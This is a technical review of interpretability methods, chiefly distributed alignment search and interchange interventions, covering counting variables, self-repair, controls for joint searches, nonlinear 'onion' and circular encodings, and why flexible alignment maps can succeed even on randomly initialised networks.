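*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, by Satchel Grant, Noah Goodman and James McClelland, compares a stored variable with a recomputed one on the same task. The network reads 1 to 20 object tokens and a trigger token, then must produce one response token per object token, followed by an end token.

Two high-level models solve the task perfectly. One keeps a running count, which goes up with each object and down with each response. The other gives every object a value of +1 and every response a value of −1, and adds up all the values again at each step.

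A recurrent network passes a single state from one token to the next, so it has to carry the count there. Grant and colleagues ran DAS on two types of recurrent network, GRUs and LSTMs, and on transformers with two layers:

| Network | IIA for the running count | IIA for the value of each token |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.95 | – |
| LSTM | 0.99 | – |
| Transformer without position information | 0.11 | 0.88 |
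| Transformer with position information | 0.13 | 0.80 |

A poor search does not explain the low scores for the count in transformers. Grant and colleagues also replaced the entire hidden state at the latest token after the first layer, and in 96.4% of trials the transformers with position information continued as they would have without the replacement. They only needed to test the first layer because no information can move between positions after the second.

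The architecture explains why. To keep a running count, each position would have to add its own token to a total that the previous position had already finished. Attention can pass such a total on only once per layer, so two layers are not enough for 20 objects. Instead, attention can read all the earlier tokens at once. Its output is a weighted average,

`Σ s_i·v_i / Σ s_i`

where v_i is the vector that token i contributes and s_i is its weight before normalisation. In a one-layer transformer trained on a simpler version of the task, Grant and colleagues inserted an additional term for an object or a response into both sums. This moved the end token to the predicted place in every trial. They had changed the count where the network computes it, without swapping any stored value.

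The high scores for the value of each token need more careful interpretation, because those swaps acted on the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, and so were close to changing the input token itself. The swaps still help to distinguish adding up tokens from relying on their positions. When Grant and colleagues inserted irrelevant tokens to break the link between position and count, the transformers with position information scored 0.935 instead of 0.80.

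If the model recomputes the count, a researcher using a joint swap to lower it from 15 to 12 would have to replace three object tokens with irrelevant ones, and a larger change would require replacing more. So if the sites that must be swapped are input tokens, and their number grows with the size of the change, that suggests the model is recomputing the count rather than reading it from a few stored copies.

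Language models sometimes seem to reread information in a similar way. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* finds that probes at a later mention of an object identify its colours only seven to nine points better than those of a distracting object. This advantage disappears within about 16 sentences of filler. The paper concludes that the model looks up the colour when needed. DAS interventions can still succeed at the token where the lookup happens, so such lookups do not rule out control at a single site.

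When a variable is stored at several sites, later layers may undo an early swap. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies instructions not to use a particular word. Replacing the state at one position with the state from a run without the instruction changed the word's probability by less than 0.01 in layers 0 to 17. Later layers could still read the instruction from other positions. In successful trials, the same replacement raised the probability by 0.24 at layer 26 and 0.38 at layer 27. If a network keeps rereading a value, a researcher may have to swap the tokens it reads from, or swap the same position at several layers.

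### Self-repair after an intervention

A swap can also have a weak effect because later components counteract it. Researchers first noticed this when they deleted parts of language models. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one attention layer is removed, another layer partly compensates. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds the same for individual attention heads in several models, but describes the compensation as imperfect and noisy.

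It's tempting to think of self-repair as a backup that switches on when something breaks. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts are active all along. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two "core" neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They then moved these neurons gradually from their value on the base input (λ = 1) to their value on a paired statement with the opposite answer (λ = −1), which is a full interchange. The contribution of a later component to the original answer followed

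`E(λ) = own + γλ`

where "own" is a constant and γ is a fixed slope. A backup that switched on would produce a bend in this line. Instead, lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at two new values with a median error of at most 9% of the component's range. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. A component with a negative slope is a counterweight: it pushes against the core neuron's signal even in an ordinary run.

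A counterweight can lower IIA. Suppose a core neuron adds 4 to the log odds of the base's answer, a counterweight subtracts 2, and the rest of the network adds 3, for a total of 5. A swap that reverses the core neuron's signal also reverses the counterweight, giving −4 + 2 + 3 = 1, so the answer stays the same. Without the counterweight, the total after the swap would be −1 and the answer would change.

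The later, compensating component gets its signal from the core, so it isn't another copy of the variable. A researcher can test for compensation by holding this component at its base value during the swap. The total is then −4 − 2 + 3 = −3, and the answer changes. This puts the network in a mixed state that may never occur naturally, so the result is better evidence of compensation than of normal behaviour.

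In Llama-3-8B, swapping the single core neuron lowered the combined margin for the correct answers from 7.78 to 3.67. IIA could miss much of this effect. The other three models each had two core neurons, and changing both affected more of the later components than changing either alone. Self-repair and storage at several sites can therefore occur together, and measuring the change in log odds alongside IIA helps to detect both.

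### Controls for a joint search

Searching over sets of sites gives a researcher many more chances to find a high IIA by accident. Wu and colleagues note that the space of possible alignments grows exponentially with model size, even before anyone combines sites. The 2,560 sites of their Alpaca prompt form about 3.3 million sets of two and 2.8 billion sets of three. If the scores were independent and no set of two had any effect, so that each had a true IIA of 50%, the best would typically score about 75% on 100 test pairs. For the 320 single sites in the earlier example, the figure was 64%.

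*Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) separates redundant causal effects, as when several sites hold copies of a variable, from synergistic ones, as when each site holds part of it. A similar problem arises here because the number of possible combinations grows faster than exponentially with the number of variables.

A subspace that covers more sites also has more free parameters. A rank-k subspace covering m sites of dimension d has k(md − k) of them. In Alpaca, a single direction has 4,095 free parameters at one site and 327,679 across all 80 positions of a layer.

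Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) show in *HyperDAS* how a freer search can exploit its objective. They trained a second network to choose which tokens to pair between source and base, and which subspace to copy. On the RAVEL benchmark, HyperDAS averaged 84.7% across the Cause and Iso scores, compared with 76.0% for a method that always used the last token of the entity's name. HyperDAS chose several tokens 53% of the time. These results don't prove that the model stores attributes at several tokens, because HyperDAS also adapts the subspace to each example.

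Sun and colleagues found several ways in which the search could cheat, and added a restriction for each:

- It could work out from the base prompt whether the answer should change, and intervene only then. They hid the relevant part of the prompt from the search.
- During training, it could paste one source token onto many base tokens, or blend many states together. Both strategies scored about 94% with blending allowed but failed when each source token could go to only one base token. They therefore added a penalty during training and enforced one-to-one pairing in the final test.
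- It could read an attribute from one token and write it to another. For three-token city names, it usually read from the last token and wrote to the second-to-last. A variant that treats source and base alike chose the last token for both.

The variant averaged 76.9%, though most of the drop came from verbs, one of the five entity types. It did slightly better than the unrestricted version on cities.

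A search may also use many sites only because it has no limit on how many it can use. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) found that even very small learned sets of neurons were spread over several attention heads. Restricting the search to a single head with the same number of neurons, then comparing the results, could show whether this spread is necessary.

The controls for single sites also apply to sets of sites. These include scoring on separate pairs and testing rival hypotheses that the intervention copies only input tokens or only the answer. The rivals need as extensive a search as the main hypothesis, and the chosen set of sites should outperform random sets of the same size. If the rivals also succeed once several sites are allowed, the joint search has added flexibility but no evidence for the variable.

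## Variables encoded nonlinearly

A site encodes a variable nonlinearly if later layers use the value stored there but no linear subspace isolates it. Even if the whole variable is stored at that site, copying any linear subspace W either fails to change the variable or also changes something else that affects the output.

Under this definition, whether a variable counts as linear also depends on what else the state encodes. If nothing else at the site affects the output, swapping the full state succeeds on every pair, so the variable counts as linear however the network arranges its values. An experiment can detect a nonlinear encoding only by using pairs that differ in other content.

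### Circles of weekdays

A variable that needs several dimensions can still be encoded linearly. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that the days of the week lie in order around a circle in the hidden states of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

Suppose Monday is at angle 0 on a circle and each later day is 360/7, or about 51, degrees further around. Monday then has the coordinates (1, 0) and Thursday (−0.90, 0.43). If the base has Monday, the source has Thursday and the researcher copies only the first coordinate, the result is (−0.90, 0), which points halfway between Thursday and Friday. If later layers pick the day nearest in angle, copying the first coordinate gives the source's day in 21 of the 49 pairs of days (43%, counting ties as failures). Copying neither coordinate gives it in 14% of pairs, and copying both gives it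 in 100%. Accuracy therefore rises with rank as it ordinarily does for a linear variable that occupies two directions.

Engels and colleagues call such a feature irreducible because no rotation of the plane splits the circle into two statistically independent features, or into two that never occur together. Latitude and longitude could be independent features that share a plane. Engels and colleagues still describe their circles as linear, in the sense that a low-dimensional linear subspace contains them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* cites a similar clarification by Olah and Jermyn, who take the linear representation hypothesis to be about whether features add and scale, not how many dimensions each one has.

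Engels and colleagues also intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, using prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They fitted a circle to the top five principal components of the state at the weekday token. Then they moved the state to the point for another day and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as swapping the entire state. When they tried other points in the plane, including points off the circle, Mistral's answer changed with the point's angle. An angle is a nonlinear function of the two coordinates, so later layers use them nonlinearly. But copying both coordinates still transfers the day, so this does not make the encoding nonlinear.

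### A variable stored as a product

Linear swaps do fail in the following example. A state has two coordinates, h1 and h2, each equal to +1 or −1, and the network outputs both U = h1 and V = h1·h2. The researcher wants to change V and keep U.

If the base state is (1, 1), then U = 1 and V = 1. If the source state is (−1, 1), then U = −1 and V = −1. After a swap of V, the network should output U = 1 and V = −1, which requires the state (1, −1). But h2 is 1 in both runs, so there is no −1 to copy. The researcher has to calculate the new value:

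`h2′ = V_source · U_base`

Copying the component along a tilted unit vector (w1, w2) does not help. It changes h2 in this example to 1 − 2·w1·w2, and because w1·w2 is at most 1/2 for a unit vector, h2 never becomes negative.

The 16 possible pairs give the following accuracies:

| What the researcher copies | All pairs | Same U, different V | Different U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0% | 50% |
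| h1 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| h2 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Both (full swap) | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| The product h1·h2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last row uses the nonlinear alignment map (h1, h1·h2). The researcher copies the second coordinate of the mapped state and then inverts the map. This is equivalent to applying the formula above.

On the minimal pairs (middle column), even copying h2 alone works perfectly, so a researcher who tests only those pairs would conclude that h2 holds V. On all pairs, the best single direction can also slightly beat the baseline. If the network uses only the signs of h1 and h2, a direction about 60 degrees from the h1 axis succeeds on 10 of the 16 pairs (62.5%), and no direction does better. A score somewhat above the baseline therefore does not prove that a search has found part of a linear variable.

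A nonlinear map can also score perfectly on a variable that the circuit never calculates. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) discuss a circuit of the same form for the hierarchical equality task in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. It calculates whether the first two objects match, then the final answer in one step from all four objects. It never calculates whether the last two match. But if +1 means "yes" and −1 means "no", the value for the last two objects equals the product of the two stored values, so the map from the U and V example would swap it with 100% accuracy.

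Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept that the circuit implements, in a minimal sense, the algorithm that compares the two pairs separately, because the map gives complete control over the relation. They doubt that it explains much about how the circuit works. There is less doubt about the U and V network, because the network outputs V and so must compute V from h1 and h2.

### The expected pattern

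Four observations together point to a nonlinear encoding:

| Observation | What it excludes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can read the variable at the site | The site lacks the information | Later layers may not use it |
| The output changes when the input changes only in this variable | The behaviour does not depend on the variable | The network may use a different algorithm |
| A full swap on minimal pairs gives the predicted output | Later layers get the value from other sites | The state may hold the variable's inputs, or only the final answer |
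| IIA stays low at every smaller rank when other content must stay the same | A linear subspace isolates the variable | The search may have failed, or the hypothesis may be wrong |

The first observation depends on the type of probe. In the U and V example, V is 1 at two opposite corners of a square and −1 at the other two. No straight line separates the two pairs, so a linear probe for V does badly. A small neural network used as a probe could learn to read V, but it might do so by multiplying two numbers that the network under study never multiplies.

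The third and fourth observations also occur when a network has merged a variable into its answer, as in the last layer of the three-bit network, where the equals sign position holds only P XOR C. The probe distinguishes this case from a nonlinear encoding because it cannot recover P from P XOR C without C.

But if the state still contains C as well as the answer, a probe can recover P and a nonlinear map can swap it perfectly. All four observations then hold, even though the network has finished using P. If a linear subspace for P works well just before the layer that combines P with C, merging is the simpler explanation.

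The fourth observation also depends on an adequate search, and even then the pattern only narrows down the explanations. Positive evidence of nonlinear encoding requires a nonlinear intervention that works, preferably one that follows from the network's mechanism.

### Onion representations in recurrent networks

The clearest such evidence comes from *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, by Róbert Csordás, Christopher Potts, Christopher Manning and Atticus Geiger. They trained GRUs, a type of recurrent network, to repeat a sequence. The network reads up to nine random tokens from a set of 30, then a start signal, and must output the same tokens in order. Each token it outputs becomes its next input.

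The networks had hidden states of 48 to 1,024 dimensions. Even the smallest reproduced 95% of test sequences without error, and those with 128 or more dimensions had perfect accuracy to two decimal places. All of a network's information about the sequence has to pass through its hidden state at the start signal, so that is the only site to consider.

Csordás and colleagues first expected each position in the sequence to have its own linear subspace. To find these subspaces, they used a variant of DAS that learns a rotation and assigns each rotated dimension to at most one position, so the rank could differ between positions. They counted a swap as correct only if the network then produced the entire predicted sequence.

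Their second hypothesis was that the subspaces hold pairs of neighbouring tokens, which for "bdac" would be "bd", "da" and "ac". Such pairs would help a network repeat a sequence, because after producing "d" it could find the pair that begins with "d" and output its second token. Every token except the first and last belongs to two pairs, so changing one of these tokens means swapping two subspaces.

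Both hypotheses failed for the smallest networks, so Csordás and colleagues looked at the gates. A GRU updates its state by

`h_t = (1 − z_t) ∘ h_{t−1} + z_t ∘ u_t`

where u_t is the new content and the gate z_t, between 0 and 1 for each dimension, sets how much of it enters. In the network with 1,024 dimensions, the gates of different dimensions shut sharply at different positions, and each group of dimensions keeps the token it held when its gate shut. In the network with 64 dimensions, all the gates close gradually and together. Each new token enters with a smaller weight than the one before.

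This suggested that the small networks mark a token's position by its magnitude. If e(b) is the vector for the token "b" and each position has 0.4 times the weight of the previous one, the state after "bda" is

`h = 1·e(b) + 0.4·e(d) + 0.16·e(a)`

The largest term determines the first output, "b". The network then receives "b" as input and subtracts e(b) from its state, which leaves "d" as the largest term. Csordás and colleagues call these onion representations, because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next. With a factor below 0.5, each token's weight is larger than all later weights combined. With a factor of 0.4, the later weights add up to less than 0.67 of the current one. Csordás and colleagues also built a simplified network that uses this scheme with the factor fixed at 0.4, and it learned the task perfectly in all five training runs.

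A one-dimensional version shows why linear swaps fail. Let two bits, x and y, each be +1 or −1, and let the state be the single number x + 0.4y. Its possible values are 1.4, 0.6, −0.6 and −1.4. The sign of the state gives x, and subtracting x leaves a remainder whose sign gives y. A linear swap can copy only the whole number or nothing, so it cannot change y alone. Both options score 50% on random pairs. Adding 0.4·(y_source − y_base) to the state changes y correctly every time and leaves x unchanged. In the real networks the state has more dimensions, but every position uses the same token directions, so a subspace that contains the token at one position also contains the tokens at the others.

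To test this account, Csordás and colleagues replaced the token at position j by adding a scaled difference of token vectors:

`h′ = h + s_j ∘ (E[new token] − E[old token])`

`s_j = g ∘ γ^j + β·j + b`

They learned the vectors E from scratch, along with g, γ, β and b, which set the scale for each dimension. The accuracies below are means of five runs:

| Intervention | d = 48 | d = 64 | d = 128 | d = 256 | d = 512 | d = 1,024 |
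|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, one subspace per token | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Linear, one subspace per pair of tokens | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Magnitude-based (onion) | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

At 48 and 64 dimensions, linear swaps almost never work, while the magnitude-based intervention usually does. The paper's introduction describes networks with 128 or more dimensions as storing tokens in linear subspaces for each position, but the accuracies support this for single tokens only at 512 and 1,024 dimensions. At 256, the linear subspaces hold pairs of tokens, and at 128, swapping even the pairs works only about half the time.

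The linear method's failure at 64 dimensions is unusually convincing because Csordás and colleagues also tested the method on matched GRUs that did not receive their own outputs while repeating the sequence, which makes peeling impossible. In these networks, the method reached 0.95 for pairs of tokens, though only 0.37 for single tokens, so it can find linear subspaces in a 64-dimensional state. There is no equivalent check at 48 dimensions, where the network without feedback did worse on the task and linear swaps reached at most 0.18.

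Ordinary probes also failed on the small networks. At 64 dimensions, a linear probe recovered the full sequence 1% of the time and a small neural network probe 4%, while a probe that decoded and removed one token at a time recovered it 97% of the time. A variable can therefore be present and in use even when both a linear and a standard nonlinear probe fail to recover it, so making the first observation in the pattern above may require a probe designed for the encoding.

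The small networks probably learned this scheme because they had limited space. According to Csordás and colleagues, distinguishing 30 tokens at each position takes about 300 distinguishable directions, while an onion representation needs only 30. But an onion representation gives access to the tokens only in a fixed order, so it is not a general form of memory. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn something similar, since language models also fit very many features into a limited state, but they did not test this.

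The magnitude-based intervention also reached 0.94 at 1,024 dimensions, where linear subspaces work perfectly. Csordás and colleagues suggest that giving each dimension its own rate of decay lets the formula imitate gates that shut one after another. Showing that an encoding is nonlinear therefore requires evidence that linear interventions fail as well as evidence that a nonlinear one works.

### Curved representations in pretrained language models

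In a paper dated 2025 that also cites research from 2026, Geiger, Harding and Icard state that "there is no known example" of a nonlinearly represented causal variable in a pretrained large language model. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), however, write in *Parasite Features* of growing evidence that neural networks encode information nonlinearly, citing the onion networks and several studies of language models. Much of the disagreement comes from the word "nonlinear", which some researchers use for any curved arrangement of values.

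*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) reports a separate circle for each digit of a number in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Probes for these circles recovered all the digits of unseen numbers with an accuracy of 0.91 and 0.92, while a probe for a single circle representing the whole value succeeded less than 1% of the time.

Levy and Geva then gave Llama prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and reversed the sign of both coordinates of one digit's circle at layer 3. This moves the digit to the opposite side of the circle, so a 7 in the tens place should become a 2 and the answer should be 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10 to 15% of trials, depending on the digit, and a close number in about half. An edit that treated the value as a point on a line gave the intended number in less than 1% of trials.

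Levy and Geva call these representations nonlinear. By the swap definition, however, a digit with its own plane is a linear variable of rank 2, and their edit is also linear, since it multiplies two coordinates by −1. The low rate of exact results could mean that the model also stores numbers in another form, or that some of the information had already moved to other tokens, as they suggest. The probe's directions may also differ from those that later layers use. Running DAS at k = 2 for each digit would test this last possibility.

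DAS does work for months and weekdays. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) studies how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" If the base is "two months after April" and the source is "six months after October", replacing April with October should make the model answer "December", two months after October. The model needs the base's "two" to get this answer, so the swap also tests whether other content survives.

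At the last token, just before the feed-forward part of layer 18, the accuracy for the month was close to 100% with k = 8. The offset (the number of months) also had a subspace that worked more than 95% of the time. Eight of 4,096 dimensions are enough to exchange a variable that forms a circle elsewhere in the same model. Right after that feed-forward part, the accuracy for the month fell by about 80 points. The model had started to combine the month with the offset, so a researcher who looked only at later layers might wrongly suspect a nonlinear encoding.

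The experiment also shows the risk of inferring an encoding from a plot. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and later turns 14 into "February", although one would expect it to rotate the month's circle by the right number of steps. When Feucht and colleagues copied the result into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to output 14, or sometimes 114. It gave the predicted sum in over 60% of trials, counting larger numbers such as 114. The sum has circular components, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. A circle for the answer's month or weekday appears at the last token only around layers 22 to 25.

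In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) find curved arrangements, or manifolds, for ages, temperatures, days and colours in Llama-3.1-8B. In their formal model, a hidden state is a sum of points from several manifolds, each lying in its own low-dimensional flat subspace. They do not claim that real networks always fit this model. If a network did, a researcher could swap a manifold's whole subspace without knowing the manifold's shape. A one-dimensional curve might need k = 3 or more, but the subspace containing it would still be linear.

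When subspaces are not at right angles, copying one also copies part of the others, which lowers IIA. An invertible linear map that stretches the space as well as rotating it can separate them, so a failure of standard DAS does not by itself mean that a nonlinear map is needed.

Curvature has a clearer effect on gradual changes. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) moved Llama's hidden state step by step from one value to another, for example from Monday's average state to Thursday's. The most likely answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday along the fitted curve, but jumped between non-adjacent days along a straight line. Across four tasks, outputs on the curved path were on average 2.8 times closer to the model's natural outputs than those on the straight path.

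This is little evidence of whether an interchange intervention would work, because both paths have the same endpoints. A swap goes from one endpoint to the other without using the states in between. Wurgaft and colleagues also note that all their experiments change the output concept directly, and they leave intermediate variables for future work.

### Two variables on one surface

Curvature could defeat linear swaps if two variables share a curved surface. Suppose the angle in a plane encodes the day and the distance from the centre encodes a second variable, r. Copying the plane transfers both. To change the day alone, the researcher would have to write

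`h′ = r_base · (cos θ_source, sin θ_source)`

which is a product of a base value and a source value, as in the U and V example. Engels and colleagues do find that the radius of their circles varies with an "intensity" component, so the full shape resembles a cone. But nobody has shown that later layers use the radius as a variable of its own.

A second experiment by Wurgaft and colleagues comes closer. The prompt is a random walk over a 5 × 5 grid of arbitrary words, from which the model learns which words are neighbours. Its hidden states form a curved sheet with the layout of the grid. Moving along one coordinate of the sheet changed the vertical position implied by the model's predictions and mostly kept the horizontal one. Steering along a straight line did not give such orderly control. But a straight line between two states is only one linear intervention, and the comparison did not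 include a search for separate row and column subspaces, which could exist even if the sheet is curved.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studies another possible example, a language model's representation of the mean and spread of the values it predicts. The model's states form one curve as the mean varies, another as the spread varies, and a surface as both vary. If the mean and spread contributed separately to the state, adding the two curves would reproduce this surface, but it does not.

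The same check works on any two variables and requires no training. If U and V contribute separately, the four states must satisfy

`h(U₂, V₂) = h(U₁, V₂) + h(U₂, V₁) − h(U₁, V₁)`

In the product example, if U₁ = V₁ = 1 and U₂ = V₂ = −1, the right-hand side is (1, −1) + (−1, −1) − (1, 1) = (−1, −3), but the actual state is (−1, 1), so the check fails. Passing the check does not guarantee that linear swaps will work. The one-dimensional onion state x + 0.4y passes because its two contributions add, but no linear swap can isolate y because both contributions lie along the same direction.

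Failing this test is not conclusive either, because the non-additive part of the state may lie along directions that later layers do not use. For the mean and the spread, the next step would be to run DAS on pairs that differ in both.

None of these studies reports a pretrained language model in which a well-tested linear search fails but a nonlinear swap of the same variable succeeds. On this evidence, the statement by Geiger, Harding and Icard still holds. They also mention a case that calls for caution about claims of nonlinear encoding. Researchers first reported a nonlinear representation of the board in a transformer trained on Othello, and later work found a linear one.

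### Formulas and flexible maps

If a linear search fails, a researcher could train a more flexible alignment map until the swaps work. Successful swaps would then be weak evidence that the model encodes the variable, because if the map can take any form, a suitable one exists for almost any algorithm. Reversible networks trained as alignment maps can succeed even when the model being tested is randomly initialised.

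A formula derived from the network's mechanism is much better evidence. The onion intervention has about 2,200 learned values at 64 dimensions. The linear search that failed on the same networks had more, with 2,016 for the rotation and 640 for assigning dimensions to positions, so greater flexibility does not explain the onion intervention's success.

Csordás and colleagues also based the form of their formula on the gates. It uses four values per dimension to set the scale at all nine positions, and it predicts that the scale shrinks roughly exponentially, which could have proved false. When they fixed γ and β at 1, which removes the exponential decay, accuracy was 0.21. On the 64-dimensional networks that could not peel, the full formula reached 0.41, compared with 0.87 on those that could. A flexible map might have succeeded on both kinds of network without showing the difference between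 them. A stricter test would fit the formula on the first six positions and predict the scale for the last three.

Interventions fitted without looking at their effect on the output have a similar advantage. The circle that Engels and colleagues moved around in has ten fitted values once the principal components are known, and its training only asked where the days lie. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for the periods of a sum on ordinary addition and then used them to change the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. Neither procedure could have learned to exploit an accidental route to the output. (The addition probes did need a strong push, with the circles enlarged tenfold, so they may capture only part of what later layers read.)

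Wurgaft and colleagues propose, as a general rule, defining a variable by coordinates on a manifold fitted to naturally occurring states, which helps to exclude contrived maps. The proposal still needs to be tested on an intermediate variable.

Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest judging a map by its predictions for new inputs. Suppose a researcher fits a map for "these two objects match" on shapes and faces, then gives the network pairs of arrows. If the map has found something the network uses, it should give the right values for the arrows without refitting. There is no reason to expect this of a map that only fits the original inputs.

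## Alignments that succeed on randomly initialised networks

A randomly initialised network has learned no algorithm, so if a search for an alignment map reaches a high IIA on one, that accuracy comes from the search and from accidental structure in the weights. The same IIA on a trained network would then be weak evidence that training produced the hypothesised variable.

### Linear maps on very wide networks

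Geiger and colleagues ran this test in the paper that introduced DAS. They ran DAS on frozen feed-forward networks with random weights, which solve the hierarchical equality task no better than chance (50%). Each input consisted of four objects with four dimensions each, 16 in total, and the width of the hidden layers varied. DAS could not raise IIA at all in small networks, but it did in networks whose hidden layers were orders of magnitude wider than the input.

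They had predicted this. Each neuron with random weights computes a random function of the input, and a very wide layer has so many neurons that some combination of them will vary with whether two objects match. A wider layer also gives the search more free parameters. By the k(d − k) count, a subspace with half the layer's dimensions has 64 at width 16 and 640,000 at width 1,600.

They conclude that DAS "cannot construct entirely new behaviors from random structure". The results on small networks support this, so the search alone is unlikely to explain the perfect IIA on their trained network with 16 neurons per layer. In the very wide networks, DAS may only have found behaviour that the random weights already made possible, but a high IIA there would still not be evidence of a learned algorithm.

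Language models may resemble the wide networks more than the small ones, because their hidden states are wide and prompts built from one template differ in only a few ways. A linear result on a language model therefore needs its own control with random weights, at the same rank and with the same number of training pairs.

### A perfect map for almost any algorithm

Geiger and colleagues noted that DAS could also use nonlinear alignment maps, but expected these to be hard to find in practice. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, by Denis Sutter, Julian Minder, Thomas Hofmann and Tiago Pimentel, examines what happens when the map can take any invertible form. Its main theorem states that, under five assumptions, any algorithm has an alignment map to any network under which every interchange intervention gives the predicted output. The assumptions are:

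1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could list them in a sequence. This holds for all finite texts.
2. Different inputs produce different hidden states at every layer.
3. At every layer, and for every possible answer, some hidden state makes the remaining layers give that answer without a tie.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable its own coordinate in the right order, with at least one coordinate per layer left over.
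5. The network solves the task.

To see how the proof works, suppose a network reads two bits, x1 and x2, keeps both in its hidden state and outputs x1. A researcher claims that the network first computes V = x1 XOR x2 and then outputs V XOR x2. The two uses of x2 cancel out, so this algorithm gives the right answer on every input, although the network never computes V.

The following steps produce a perfect alignment map anyway:

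1. Give each hidden state a new code in which every coordinate identifies the input by itself. The inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) could have the codes (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4).
2. Assign the first coordinate to V. Copying it from the source (1, 1) into the base (1, 0) gives the mixed code (4, 3).
3. Work out the predicted answer from the mixed code. The 4 identifies the source, where V = 0, and the 3 identifies the base, where x2 = 0. The algorithm therefore predicts 0 XOR 0 = 0.
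4. Choose where the inverse map sends the mixed code. No input produces (4, 3), so it can go to any unused hidden state, including one from which the network outputs 0.

Repeating steps 3 and 4 for all 12 mixed codes gives an IIA of 100%. The map works like a lookup table, and V exists only in the map.

The general proof does this layer by layer. Countably many inputs and interventions produce only countably many hidden states, so there are always enough real numbers to give each one a code. The third assumption guarantees that every answer is produced by some hidden state. Because the network is continuous, nearby states give the same answer, so there is always an unused state for the inverse map to return. The leftover coordinate stores the information about the base that later steps need.

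Sutter and colleagues argue that the assumptions are reasonable in practice. They also prove that a transformer with random weights satisfies the second assumption with probability 1, if its numbers have unlimited precision. Two inputs could share a hidden state only if a randomly drawn weight happened to take one exact value.

The theorem's fifth assumption excludes randomly initialised networks, yet some of the paper's most striking experiments use them. The proof uses this assumption for runs without an intervention, where the map and its inverse cancel out and the answer depends on the network alone. A swap between two different inputs always produces a mixed code, which the map can send to a state with the predicted answer even if the network fails the task. This construction suggests why swaps can succeed on randomly initialised networks.

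The theorem also does not imply that gradient descent can find the map, or that a map learned from some inputs will work on others. A lookup table for 1,000 inputs needs 999,000 entries for mixed codes, and nothing in the proof implies that one entry helps predict another. Whether practical maps behave the same way is an empirical question.

### Reversible networks on the equality task

For their nonlinear maps, Sutter and colleagues used reversible residual networks, or RevNets. Each layer of a RevNet splits its input into two halves, a and b, and computes

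`a′ = a + F(b)`

`b′ = b + G(a′)`

where F and G are small neural networks. Subtracting the same terms in reverse order recovers a and b exactly, so the whole map is invertible even if F and G are not. More layers, or a larger hidden size in F and G, make the map more flexible.

They repeated the hierarchical equality experiment with a three-layer network of width 16 that answered more than 99% of questions correctly. They trained each map on 1.28 million interventions and tested it on 10,000 new ones. With linear maps, IIA for the equality relations fell substantially at the third layer, as in the original experiment. With a ten-layer RevNet as the map, IIA was close to perfect at all three layers.

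With a single-layer RevNet as the map, mean IIA at the first layer of the trained network rose with both the map's hidden size and the rank k. At k = 8, the most complex map also reached more than 80% on a randomly initialised network, which rescales to at least 0.60 against a baseline of about 50%. This is the best of five runs, but with 10,000 test interventions the standard error is only about half a percentage point, so choosing the best run cannot explain the result.

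As the network trained, the accuracy of simpler maps gradually approached that of more complex ones. Before training, later layers were easier to align than earlier ones, the reverse of the pattern for linear maps after training. A researcher who used only the largest RevNet would therefore see little difference between layers and lose the evidence of where the network computes its variables.

### Why the third layer is a special case

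It is tempting to conclude from the RevNet result that the equality relations are present at the third layer in nonlinear form. But linear maps would do badly there in any network with this architecture. Only a linear readout follows the third hidden layer, so the network answers "true" when a score w·h + c is positive. After a swap of a linear subspace W, the score is

`(w − p)·h_base + p·h_source + c, where p = W Wᵀ w`

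This is the sum of one number that depends only on the base and another that depends only on the source. The high-level model predicts "true" exactly when the source's left relation equals the base's right relation, and no such sum can implement this rule.

Suppose one base has a matching right pair and another does not, and one source has a matching left pair and another does not. Together they form four combinations. The scores should be positive for the two combinations in which the relations agree and negative for the other two. But each of these two groups contains both bases and both sources once, so their scores have the same total. That total cannot be both positive and negative, so at least one of the four swaps must fail. If all four combinations are equally common, no linear subspace at the third layer can exceed 75% accuracy, whatever the weights.

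A RevNet avoids this limit because its inverse can compare the two relations and write the correct answer into the hidden state. The near-perfect IIA shows that information about both relations survives at the third layer. However, the network's output depends on that layer only through a single score. The network can therefore no longer use the relations as separate variables, so the surviving information does not count as a nonlinear encoding of them.

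Sutter and colleagues also measured how close the hidden states of different inputs come to each other. They compared 1.28 million samples with a random subset of 10,000, and averaged the smallest distances over ten seeds:

| Smallest distance between two states | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any two samples | 0.085 | 0.00057 | 0.00045 | 0.00033 |
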